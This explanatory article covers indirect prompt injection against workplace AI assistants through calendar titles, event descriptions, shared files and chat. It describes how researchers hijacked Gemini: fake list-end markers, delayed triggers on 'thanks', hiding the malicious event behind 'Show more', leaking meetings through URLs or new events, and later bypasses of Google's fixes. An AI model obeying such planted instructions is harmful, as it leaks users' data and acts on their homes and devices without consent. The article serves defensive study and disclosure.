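# Calendar invitations, shared documents and workplace chat as routes for prompt injection

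## How other people's text reaches a workplace assistant

Office software now includes AI assistants such as Google's Gemini, Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They can tell a user what meetings are scheduled for tomorrow or where the budget file is, because they can read that user's calendar, files, mail or chat. Other people write much of that text. Anyone who can send a meeting invitation, share a document or post in a channel can get text to someone else's assistant, which may follow instructions in it as if the user had typed them.

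Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in content that an assistant reads while working for someone else, so that the assistant acts on them. The malicious instructions are the payload. An injection surface is a place where someone other than the user can write text that the user's assistant will read, such as a calendar that accepts outside invitations or a public chat channel.

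Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that when a chatbot fetches outside text, an attacker can plant instructions where it is likely to look, without using the chatbot directly. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. Most people had previously thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications they built with OpenAI's models. One mock application had a mailbox and an address book, and an incoming email got it to send the malicious instructions on to the user's contacts. The mailbox was simulated and returned prepared content, so the result showed that a model would follow such instructions, but not how a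 finished office product would behave.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model works from its context, which is all the text it has when it produces an answer or an action. For a workplace assistant, the context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any office data the assistant has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and uses every part in the same way, to predict what comes next.

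SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection, but developers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values, so the database never runs a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such separation between instructions and data. He gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the tool to approve the CV and the tool treats that line as an instruction. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged person can get to act with those privileges on their behalf. He thinks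 there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

Developers label the parts of the context to distinguish the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools such as a calendar search, but models don't reliably go by these labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical neutral text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only what a label does inside the model. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed. Style had more influence than the label, and text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as the user's even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2 percent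 where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70 percent where they found the most.

Not every planted command works. In one test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models ignored a plain planted command at least 98% of the time. The researchers suspect that models have learned to recognize known attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar wording.

The confusion can also arise without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client, told the model never to act on requests inside emails, and asked it only to summarise. The writer of one friendly email about a team event wanted a confirmation, and the model sent it.

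They also proposed a way to measure the problem. A short probe question whose answer contains an otherwise unlikely word, such as "What do you call a group of crows?", is placed once among the instructions and once inside the data. Among the cases where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, the separation score is the share in which it does not appear when the same probe is in the data. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would score 1. On a set of 9,160 examples, none of the models tested scored high, and careful prompting and further training, the usual remedies, either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models are now old, but later work by Ye and colleagues suggests that the underlying weakness persists in newer ones.

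### One invitation, four steps

A stranger to the company could send an employee a meeting invitation whose title contains an instruction for the employee's assistant.

An attacker can deliver a prompt injection through a calendar invitation without the user doing anything. In their study of Gemini, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) assumed that the sender needs little more than an email address. A sharing default determines whether the event appears on the calendar before the user replies. This is the setting, in force unless someone changes it, that controls who can place content where a user or assistant will find it. Once the event is on the calendar, the payload can stay there for days. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that a filter that checks only what the user types will miss it.

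Next, the assistant reads the invitation. This step needs a trigger, which is the user request or automatic event that makes the assistant read or act on the payload. Here, the user asks what meetings they have tomorrow. Anthropic lists almost exactly that question as a sample for Claude's Google Calendar connector. A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or change data held in another company's service. The user has not opened the invitation and may not know that it exists, but its title enters the context alongside the genuine meetings. This happens because one read can return text belonging to several owners, as *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) observes of agents generally.

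The assistant may then act on the injected text, or it may just report the odd title as a title. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) ran 104 follow-up cases on a search assistant and confirmed no hijacks even with their defence off, so getting text into the context is necessary for an attack but not enough. If the model does follow the injected instructions, the damage depends on its tools. Claude's calendar connector is read-only. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, the assistant can create events but cannot invite people to them or edit an existing event's description. Google says Gemini Enterprise, its version for organisations, can also update events. The user usually just carries on with the conversation at this step, unless the product stops to ask for confirmation. In the Gemini invitation study, some actions did not run until the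 user said thank you.

Finally, the attack sends data out of the conversation or causes an effect outside it. To receive stolen data, the attacker needs an exit route, such as a link, a remotely loaded image or a calendar event that they can read. A link with the data in its address works only if the user clicks it, but an image can work without a click because the application requests it from the attacker's server as soon as it displays the answer. An attack meant only to delete a meeting or switch on a boiler needs no exit route, because it is complete once that happens.

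### Strangers, guests and colleagues

The sender in this example is a stranger to the organisation and relies on channels that accept unsolicited content, in practice email and invitations. An invited guest or partner has more routes. A supplier, for example, may share a project folder with the user or hold a guest account in the company's workspace. A workspace (also called a tenant) is one organisation's separate area in a collaboration service, with its own members and settings. Earlier contact can also help a sender. Nassi and colleagues note that Google's calendar can treat a sender as known after a past exchange by email or calendar, which gets the sender's invitation past a setting meant for strangers.

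A colleague who plants an injection can already read a good deal of the workplace's material, but the assistant may be able to read more. In the Slack AI attack of August 2024, which the security firm PromptArmor described in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker could post in the workspace but could not open the victim's private channels, which the victim's assistant could read. Attackers may also have motives other than corporate espionage. Nassi and colleagues list a boss or a spouse who wants to know where the user is.

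Wang and colleagues distinguish bystanders from participants by how much the task depends on their text, which is separate from how close they are to the organisation. A bystander's text happens to turn up during the task, like a stranger's invitation in a list of tomorrow's meetings, and any attempt by a bystander to redirect the assistant is illegitimate. The task needs a participant's text. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, for example, the biller is entitled to state the amount, and a wrong amount is ordinary false data, but the biller is not entitled to have the assistant hand over a password. Wang and colleagues therefore count a participant's text as injection only when it aims at an outcome that the writer has no authority to claim or decide.

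This makes defences harder to design. An assistant loses little by ignoring a bystander's text, but it has to take the facts from the bill without following any instructions in it.

### What the assistant reads, and whether anyone asked it to

Almost any text field can carry a payload if the assistant reads it. The fields that matter in office suites are these:

- In calendars, the event title and the description, both of which the organiser writes.
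- In file stores, the file name and the body. The name can matter even if nobody opens the file, since an assistant may read it when it lists what people have shared.
- In chat, the message and any attached file.

Nassi and colleagues list event titles, email subjects and shared file names as places for a payload, which are short fields that few people would think of as documents. Products differ in what they take in. Google states that Gemini Apps cannot access comments or images in Docs, which rules out some hiding places. Slack says that its AI search uses channel messages, direct messages and most types of uploaded file. Its *Privacy Principles* also lists canvases (Slack's built-in documents), emails uploaded as files, and linked documents from Google Drive and SharePoint. When Slack brought files into its AI answers in August 2024, PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer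 need to be in Slack, because a user could download a PDF with hidden text and upload it to a channel. PromptArmor had not tested this but thought it highly likely to work.

An item can enter the context because the user names it, for example by asking for a summary of a particular document. The user has then at least chosen the item, and may have seen who shared it. The other way is retrieval, in which the user only asks a question and the assistant chooses the items, by searching the user's data and copying matches into its context. Slack AI's answers can draw on public channels as well as the user's own private channels and direct messages, and PromptArmor's attacker exploited this with a public channel whose only member was the attacker.

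Retrieval is also an obstacle for the attacker. A typical system turns the question and every stored item into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. It ranks the items by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, and copies the top few into the context. A payload about stealing passwords is therefore unlikely to rank high for a question about travel expenses. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 standard search collections in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* and found that ordinary questions never retrieved a payload that nobody had tuned for retrieval. They also showed that an attacker who tunes the text can get it retrieved almost every time.

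Getting an assistant to retrieve a planted item is hardly a barrier with calendars. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for assuming that the user asks about the "latest email", which guarantees that the planted item comes up. That criticism may be fair for email, but calendar users normally ask this kind of question. A request for tomorrow's meetings calls for every event on that date, whatever its title.

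An attacker can reach more people through shared content than through an invitation, which affects only its recipients. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* notes that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

### What "zero-click" leaves out

A zero-click attack does not require the user to act on the malicious item, for example by opening an invitation or following a link in an email. The attack may still depend on the user asking the assistant an ordinary question, a condition that many descriptions omit.

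EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known example. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that the attack worked with no user interaction, yet in their own account a user asks Copilot for something. Their claim refers mainly to how the data got out. A simpler version of the attack put a link in Copilot's answer that the user had to click, while the full version used an image that loaded automatically. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also list the flaw as requiring no user interaction.

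Nassi and colleagues settled on "1/2-click" for their attacks, between zero-click and one-click, because the victim has to ask about their meetings but people check them several times a day. Their risk scale is more informative. It gives 3 points to an attack that needs no interaction, 2 to one that relies on a frequent request such as asking for the next meetings, 1 to one that relies on a rarer request such as asking for recent Google Docs, and 0 to one that needs extensive help from the victim.

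The word also fits the Slack AI theft badly, but for a different reason. The victim never opened the attacker's message, but the data reached the attacker only when the victim clicked a link in the assistant's reply. An attack that involves no user action needs an assistant that starts work by itself, such as one that processes mail as it arrives. Greshake and colleagues had already described that possibility in 2023.

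## Invitation titles that took over Gemini

In early 2025 Nassi and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to a Gemini user by sending calendar invitations. They attacked the Gemini web and mobile applications and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini, all of which were already in public use. Their typical user is a private person who keeps meetings in Google Calendar and controls home appliances through the assistant, so several of the attacks take effect in the home. An employee's calendar is exposed to the same kind of attack. Nassi and colleagues presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025 as an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office suite.

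The attacker in these tests knows the target's email address and owns a laptop, but has no training in machine learning. The payload is the event's title, written mostly in plain English. The titles begin with fake markers for the end of the event list, so that the words after them don't look like calendar data. They then claim that the user has asked Gemini to take on some role. This exploits models' tendency to rely more on the style of text than on its labels, which Ye and colleagues later measured.

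Only one of Google Calendar's three invitation settings automatically adds a stranger's invitation to the calendar. In WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, a senior director of security products for Google Workspace, contends that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also run some of the attacks through an email subject or a document title, but that doesn't address his claim about the calendar. The dispute matters less when the attacker is a colleague, a spouse or a former friend, whom the calendar may already treat as known.

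### How a title reached the model in charge

Nassi and colleagues describe Gemini as an orchestrator model and a set of specialised agents. The orchestrator handled the conversation with the user, planned the steps of a request and assigned each step to an agent. Each agent had tools for one kind of job. The calendar agent could list, create and delete events, the Google Home agent could operate lights, boilers and windows, and the utilities agent could open apps and web pages on an Android phone.

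Google had placed two restrictions on the agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent. The agents also did not share context, and the orchestrator received only their output.

Keeping the agents' contexts separate did not protect against a malicious title, because the title was part of the calendar agent's output. When the user asked about upcoming events, the orchestrator started the calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned a list that included the attacker's title. The list then entered the orchestrator's own context, where the title could affect later steps of the conversation. Stricter separation would not have removed the payload, because an assistant has to pass on meeting titles to tell people about their meetings.

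### Effects on the conversation and the calendar

Nassi and colleagues divide the attacks into five classes, which differ mainly in how far the effect spreads beyond the conversation where the assistant read the title.

The narrowest class is short-term context poisoning, which changes what the assistant says in one conversation. In one demonstration, the user asked for their meetings and then thanked the assistant, which replied with a recommendation to invest in a Kickstarter project and a link. In another, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. The researchers argue that an attacker could use the same method for phishing, by linking to a page that collects passwords or card numbers. They expect people to trust such a link more from Google's assistant than from an unsolicited email, which is plausible, but they did not test it on users. *Google’s Gemini AI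 Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* (Witts, 2025) reports that the researchers showed a version at the Black Hat conference with the link disguised as a GitHub address.

Long-term memory poisoning can influence Gemini's answers weeks after the original conversation. The payload gets something written to "Saved Info", where Gemini stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. An attacker could, for example, have Gemini always speak in favour of one investment. The researchers did not demonstrate this class of attack themselves. They credit Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who had already planted false memories in the Gemini web application. Their own technique seems to have failed here. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, one of the three researchers, writes that it had triggered other tools but had not got Gemini to save anything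 to long-term memory. He suspects that Google checked that feature more strictly.

In the class of attacks the researchers call tool misuse, the same agent reads the payload and does the damage with its own tools. When a user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, the calendar agent deleted one of the user's meetings at random. The payload included an instruction to spare the malicious event, so that event stayed on the calendar and could work again. The researchers also got Gemini to add events that the user had not asked for. Either change is easy to reverse, but a user who doesn't notice it may miss a meeting or turn up to one that doesn't exist.

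### Waiting for the user to say thanks

Only the orchestrator may start an agent, which should have confined the damage to the calendar. Yair recalls that Google's safeguards did stop a payload from immediately activating an unrelated agent. The researchers got round this with a payload containing instructions for Gemini to wait until the user next typed a common polite reply, such as "thanks", before acting.

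They used the method to open the windows of a flat, and the attack ran as follows:

1. The user asked Gemini about their meetings, and the orchestrator started the calendar agent.
2. The agent returned the list of events, and the malicious title entered the orchestrator's context.
3. Gemini answered the question, and nothing else happened.
4. The user thanked Gemini.
5. The orchestrator treated the thanks as the condition set in the title, started the Google Home agent and had it open the windows.

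The orchestrator started both agents, as it was allowed to, and it started the Google Home agent in response to a real message from the user. The rule controlled which component could start an agent, regardless of whose instruction that component was following.

Nassi and colleagues call this class automatic agent invocation. WIRED reports that when they used it in a Tel Aviv flat, the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical effects.

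Delayed triggering predates this research. Rehberger first demonstrated it against Gemini in February 2024 and did so again in February 2025, so Google had evidently not closed the gap in that year. The method works only if the user continues the conversation after the calendar answer, because the payload remains only in that conversation's context. Many people thank an assistant, which can serve as the trigger, and an attacker can choose another likely reply instead. In one demonstration that WIRED reports, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, the user answered "no", and a Zoom call began.

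### From Gemini to other apps on the phone

The Zoom call belongs to the fifth class, automatic app invocation, in which the orchestrator starts the utilities agent, which opens another app. Nassi and colleagues point out that this extends the attack beyond Gemini's permissions, because the other app acts with whatever permissions the user has given it. A user who takes video calls on a phone has usually let Zoom use the camera. The class affects only Android, where the operating system lets Gemini open apps this way.

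In the video attack, the payload contained the address of a meeting that the attacker controlled. After the user thanked Gemini, the phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and streamed video of the user. The researchers repeated the attack with an email that carried the payload in its subject line.

Opening a web page was enough for three other attacks. The researchers estimated the user's location from the device's IP address, which any web server sees when a device connects to it. A page could also start downloading a file to the phone. The researchers could also extract details of the user's meetings by including them in the web address being opened.

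To leak the meetings, the researchers sent two invitations. One title made Gemini include in its answer a web address ending in the names of the day's events. The other made Gemini open that address once the user said thanks, so the user did not have to click anything. The attacker's server then recorded a request containing the titles of six meetings, all test events the researchers had created.

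An email with a payload in its subject line leaked the subject of another email in the same way. Nassi and colleagues did not build a worm from this, but they reason that an attacker could make one that collects the victim's contacts and emails them the same payload.

### How extra events hid the malicious one

Most people would find a meeting odd if its title were a paragraph of commands to Gemini. An attacker can hide the title by sending several invitations, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, which draws on an account by SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works. The interface displayed only five events and put the rest behind a "Show more" button. If the malicious event was the sixth, the user saw five ordinary titles, while Gemini read all six. Witts also saw the researchers use the button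 in their Black Hat demonstration of the smart-home attacks.

This hides the title from someone who reads only the short list. Anyone who expands the list or opens the calendar on the right day will find it, but by then the assistant may already have acted.

### How much the demonstrations prove

The researchers responsibly ran every test on their own Gemini accounts, since some of the attacks leak data or open windows. They gave Google video recordings of the attacks. This is good evidence that the attacks could work on the real products in early 2025, and better evidence of that than tests on a simulated mailbox.

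Nassi and colleagues report no repeat trials or success rates, so a reader can't tell how often a given title worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares attacks of this type with the stages of conventional malware, suggests that the Zoom attack didn't work every time. It notes that a question about the calendar may activate the payload but "isn't guaranteed" to do so.

The researchers write that they demonstrated 14 attacks, but their paper describes new demonstrations of 11. It extrapolates from other attacks to phishing and the worm, and cites Rehberger for disinformation. It also prints the windows payload as the lights payload, probably by mistake, so another team could not repeat the lights attack from the paper as it stands.

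A larger discrepancy concerns where the payloads were placed. The paper's summary table lists a Google Doc as the source of the abuse, spam, phishing and disinformation. But the text says that every demonstration of short-term context poisoning used the title of a calendar invitation, and it labels the printed payloads for the abuse and spam as invitation titles. On their website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say they demonstrated all of the attacks with a calendar invitation, but also that Google Doc titles can carry a payload. The paper contains no Google Doc payload. The study therefore documents calendar titles and email subjects well as injection surfaces, but the only support for document titles is the researchers' own statements.

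### Working the risk score

The study's most quoted result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Nassi and colleagues calculated this figure using a scoring method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines ratings for impact and likelihood.

"Invitation Is All You Need" rates the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm of each threat as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. The worst of the four ratings becomes the threat's overall impact. Opening the windows is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the user at home. Its overall impact is therefore critical.

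The researchers rated the likelihood of each attack by scoring six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and averaging the scores. They did this twice, once for the attacks as they found them and once with their proposed defences in place.

| Factor | Attack as demonstrated | Attack against the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
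| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a researcher with a doctorate in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the defences are built) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". A grid then combines the impact and likelihood ratings into a risk rating. A critical impact is rated a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely. By this method, the proposed defences lower the risk of opened windows from critical to medium.

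All of these numbers are the researchers' judgements. "Very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeys the payload, so an attack that worked once in a hundred tries would get the same score as one that always worked.

The result with defences is also close to a boundary. If any one factor scored one point higher, the average would be 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely", and the risk of opened windows would be high instead of medium. One point less in the original scores would have lowered the original result from critical to very high.

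The complete results, with the way in which the researchers supported each threat, are as follows:

| Outcome | Support in the paper | Risk as found | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the user through Zoom | Invitation and email | Critical | Medium |
| Opened windows | Invitation | Critical | Medium |
| Leaked emails | Email | Critical | Medium |
| Worm | Argument only | Critical | Medium |
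| Leaked meetings | Two invitations | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Argument from the spam attack | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech | Invitation | High | Low |
| Boiler switched on | Invitation | High | Low |
| Lights controlled | Invitation | High | Low |
| User's location found | Invitation | High | Low |
| Spam | Invitation | Medium | Very low |
| Deleted events | Invitation | Medium | Very low |
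| Downloaded file | Invitation | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Rehberger's earlier attack | Low | Very low |

Ten of these 14 threats have a high risk or worse, which is 71%, not the headline 73%. The higher figure probably comes from the researchers' table, which has 15 entries because it lists the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email. Eleven of 15 is 73%. The researchers also spoke of 15 exploits when they described the work for conferences. The difference is small, but the headline percentage counts one outcome twice.

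The researchers also report disinformation as a low risk, but its minor impact and "very likely" likelihood make it a medium risk on their grid. This discrepancy does not affect the share of threats rated high or above.

### The defences that the researchers proposed

The lower scores depend on five defences working together. Two of them resemble what Google already had. Nassi and colleagues recommend that agents share only their output with the orchestrator and that no agent be able to start another, but their own attacks had got past both rules. They would also limit each response to one agent and require the user's confirmation before that agent uses another tool. This would stop a payload that tries to do everything at once, but it might not stop delayed triggering, which uses the calendar agent in one response and the Google Home agent in the next.

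A third defence, called control flow integrity, addresses the attack more directly. Once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant would need the user's confirmation before starting other agents or opening apps. This rule depends on what the context already contains, so it would still apply when the user says thanks. But a user who asks about tomorrow's meetings and then wants the heating on would have to confirm an ordinary request.

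They also propose simple filters on each agent's inputs and outputs, such as a list of offensive words and a check for the @ sign that Gemini used to call an agent by name. Finally, the assistant could work out its response twice, once with the outside data and once without it, and ask the user for confirmation if the two responses lead to different actions. This would expose an invitation title that makes Gemini open the windows, because without the title nothing would call for the Google Home agent.

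The researchers did not build or test this combination. The drop in the risk scores follows from their assumption that defeating it would take expert skills, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge and months of work. They left out a countdown with a cancel button, which they recommend only as a last resort because it relies on the user to notice the attack.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and met Google's staff online on 6 March. Google asked for 90 days, until late May, to develop and deploy fixes. In June it published a description of its defences for Gemini, and on 26 June it asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. They presented the work in August. Google paid them a bounty, according to Witts. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam* notes that it isn't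 clear when between February and June the fixes took effect.

In its June description, Google (2025) says that it trained the Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks and then added five layers of protection around them. The Hacker News (2025) explains what most of the layers do:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in content and filter them out.
- Gemini adds special markers to untrusted text, such as an email, to steer the model away from following instructions in it. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement".
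- Gemini removes web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service considers dangerous, and does not load images from outside addresses, which closes the exit route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- The user has to confirm risky actions.
- Gemini notifies users about security problems that it has dealt with.

Nassi and colleagues note that when they ran their tests, these measures either did not work against their attacks or were not yet in place. Google replied that it strengthened three of the layers. It extended confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or device control. It improved the detection and removal of suspicious links. It also deployed a classifier for malicious instructions and better protection against commands hidden in content that reaches the user.

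Asking the user to confirm actions is the most direct defense against delayed triggering, since a user who says "thanks" would then see a request to open the windows. Removing links helps against phishing and against data leaks through web addresses. Neither defense stops a reply that only insults the user or praises an investment, because there is no action to confirm and any link may be harmless. Against those attacks, Google relies on its classifiers and the model's own resistance. Wen told WIRED that Google looks for signs of injection when a prompt arrives, while the model reasons about its answer, and in the answer itself. The markers on untrusted text are probably the weakest layer on their own, because models follow labels unreliably.

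Google says it tested the fixes by rerunning the original payloads with many variations, and that the tests confirmed that the defences worked. It gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how often the attacks fail now or how often they succeeded before.

Google also describes the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on Google's own products. In the same reply, Google thanks the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". The word "theoretical" is fair only in the sense that nobody is known to have used the attacks on a real victim. Wen told WIRED that no such use was known and that the research had accelerated Google's work on defences.

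### What happened to the fixes

Yair tested the new defences, and his results partly support Google. Gemini refused every time he retried the old delayed trigger, though SafeBreach does not say how many attempts he made. He also found that Gemini no longer opened web addresses that Safe Browsing didn't recognise as safe.

Yair then found a way round both obstacles. He put the payload in a phone notification from a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and used Gemini's voice assistant. Gemini's check on delayed actions appeared to depend on whether the user had agreed to the action, and Yair got users to agree without knowing what they were agreeing to. He could again open windows and start a Zoom video, and could now also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which the earlier work had not achieved. He reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, a week after the DEF CON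 talk. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks.

This is evidence that the researchers' scores for attacks on a defended assistant were too low. The comparison is imperfect because Google's defences were not the exact combination they proposed. But Yair did not need a cluster of processors or inside knowledge of the safeguards. He worked out how they behaved by trial and error, and the new payloads were still written in ordinary language. An estimate of several months' preparation therefore looks too long.

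Yair concludes that the design is at fault. He argues that as long as one model receives the system's instructions and the user's in the same place, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. Google's response is to keep improving its layers of defense, and it accepts in a later post that it cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and for all. Calendar invitations also remained exploitable. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Miggo disclosed another attack in January 2026 that copied private meeting details into a new event that the attacker could read.

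## Event descriptions that leaked private meetings after the first fixes

On 19 January 2026 the application security firm Miggo disclosed another calendar attack on Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had already listed calendar invites among the places where attackers hide instructions to steal data. Miggo's attack still passed a summary of a user's private meetings to the attacker, without using a link, an image or another app on the user's phone.

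### From an ordinary question to a leak

Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report at length. The researchers sent a user an invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini to summarise all the user's meetings on a particular day, write the summary into the description of a new event, and tell the user that the slot was free.

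The attack took effect when the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's, and followed the attacker's instructions. The user saw only a short reply saying that the time was free. The reply came from the payload, so it could be wrong, and a user who relied on it might book over a real meeting. CyberInsider adds that the new event was titled "free", so a user who noticed it might have taken it for a note about availability.

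The attack worked only if the user asked about their schedule, but they didn't have to open the invitation or approve anything. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, told The Hacker News (2026) that it worked "without any direct user interaction", though TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* more accurately describes the interaction as minimal.

Miggo's attack was simpler than the one Nassi and colleagues had used to leak meetings, which required two invitations, an Android phone that opened a web page, and a user who said thank you. Because Gemini could both read and create events, Miggo needed one invitation and one question. Under the 2025 study's classification, this is tool misuse. The attack did not need delayed triggering because it did not have to start a second agent.

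Putting the payload in the description probably also helped hide it, because a calendar shows event titles at a glance, but people usually see a description only when they open the event.

### Who could read the new event

Gemini wrote the stolen summary into the new event on the user's own calendar, where the attacker read it. The data never had to leave Google's service, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it, and a company watching its network for suspicious web requests would have found none.

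This works only if the attacker can read the details of new events on the victim's calendar. According to CyberInsider, whether the attacker could see the event depended on the organisation's calendar sharing settings. Miggo says attackers could see it "in many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE says "some". Neither gives a figure, so the share of companies that were exposed is unknown.

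Suppose a company lets employees read the details of one another's calendars. One employee has three meetings on Thursday and has marked one of them, with a lawyer, as private. Her colleagues can read about the other two, but for the private one they see only that she is busy. Gemini has her permissions, so it can read all three. When it copies them into a new event that she has not marked private, her colleagues can read about the meeting with the lawyer there.

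The same attack would fail at the last step in a company where colleagues see only when someone is free or busy. Gemini would still write the summary, but the colleague would see only another busy period. A stranger with no access to the calendar would see nothing. Inviting the attacker to the new event would have let them read the summary without access to the calendar, but according to Google's help page, Gemini Apps cannot invite people to events.

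The attacker therefore had to get an invitation onto the calendar and be able to read what appeared there afterwards. A colleague could usually do both, as could an outsider who had taken over a colleague's account. An outside partner with whom the user shared a calendar could possibly do both too. Most strangers could only get an invitation onto the calendar, so the attack mainly let people who could already see part of a calendar read the rest.

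SiliconANGLE reports that Miggo's researchers call the result an authorization bypass. Google Calendar enforced its permissions in that the attacker never opened a private meeting. But those permissions apply to individual events, and Gemini moved information from an event the attacker could not read to one they could. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described.

The security firm Praetorian, in a comment quoted by The Hacker News, says that data can leak through any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to, however tightly the developer has restricted the chat window. Praetorian got assistants to reveal their hidden instructions by having them write the instructions into form fields. Removing links and blocking images can only prevent leaks through the assistant's answer.

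### Payloads that look like ordinary requests

Miggo distinguishes between text that is recognisably malicious and text that is harmful only because of what the assistant can do with it. Eliyahu calls the first syntactic and the second semantic. Traditional application security looks mostly for syntactic signs, such as database commands typed into a web form, script tags or odd characters meant to break out of a text field. Software can find these by matching patterns, because ordinary users rarely type them.

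Miggo's payload had no such signs. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes a description of it as "plausible as a user request" but harmful "when executed with the model tool's permissions". A busy person might well ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings and save the summary in the calendar. The same request is an attack when an outsider has written it and can read the result, but neither fact appears in the wording.

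A classifier can do better than a list of forbidden words because it learns from examples and can recognise a malicious request in new wording. CyberInsider notes that Google already had a separate model checking prompts. But a classifier that sees only the text treats the same words the same way, whoever wrote them. It can't block the request to summarise meetings in Miggo's payload without also blocking users who want a summary.

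Attacks are also rare, so a strict classifier can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If ten of a million event descriptions were malicious, a classifier that caught nine of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless descriptions would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine would be real. These numbers are invented, but any company that filters calendars on a large scale faces the same problem and so has a reason to let plausible text pass.

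Miggo somewhat overstates how innocent its payload was. The first two instructions could have come from a user, but the third told Gemini what to answer, and a user asking whether they are free has no reason to dictate the answer. The location was also a clue, because event descriptions normally hold agendas, addresses and dial-in details. A classifier given the text's source could therefore treat any command to the assistant as suspicious. It would still make mistakes, because organisers do write things like "please summarise last month's figures before we meet", but it would have more evidence than the words alone.

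Miggo similarly recommends systems that check what an assistant is doing while it runs, work out whose intention an action serves and track where data came from. Tracking the data could have helped in two ways here. Gemini could have treated the instruction as the inviter's, not the user's, and the summary could have kept the restrictions of the meetings it described. Miggo sells application security, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need new protection, and the press accounts of its report describe no test of such a system. Its reasoning is still sound, because the harm depended on where text came from and where it went.

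### What the attack got past

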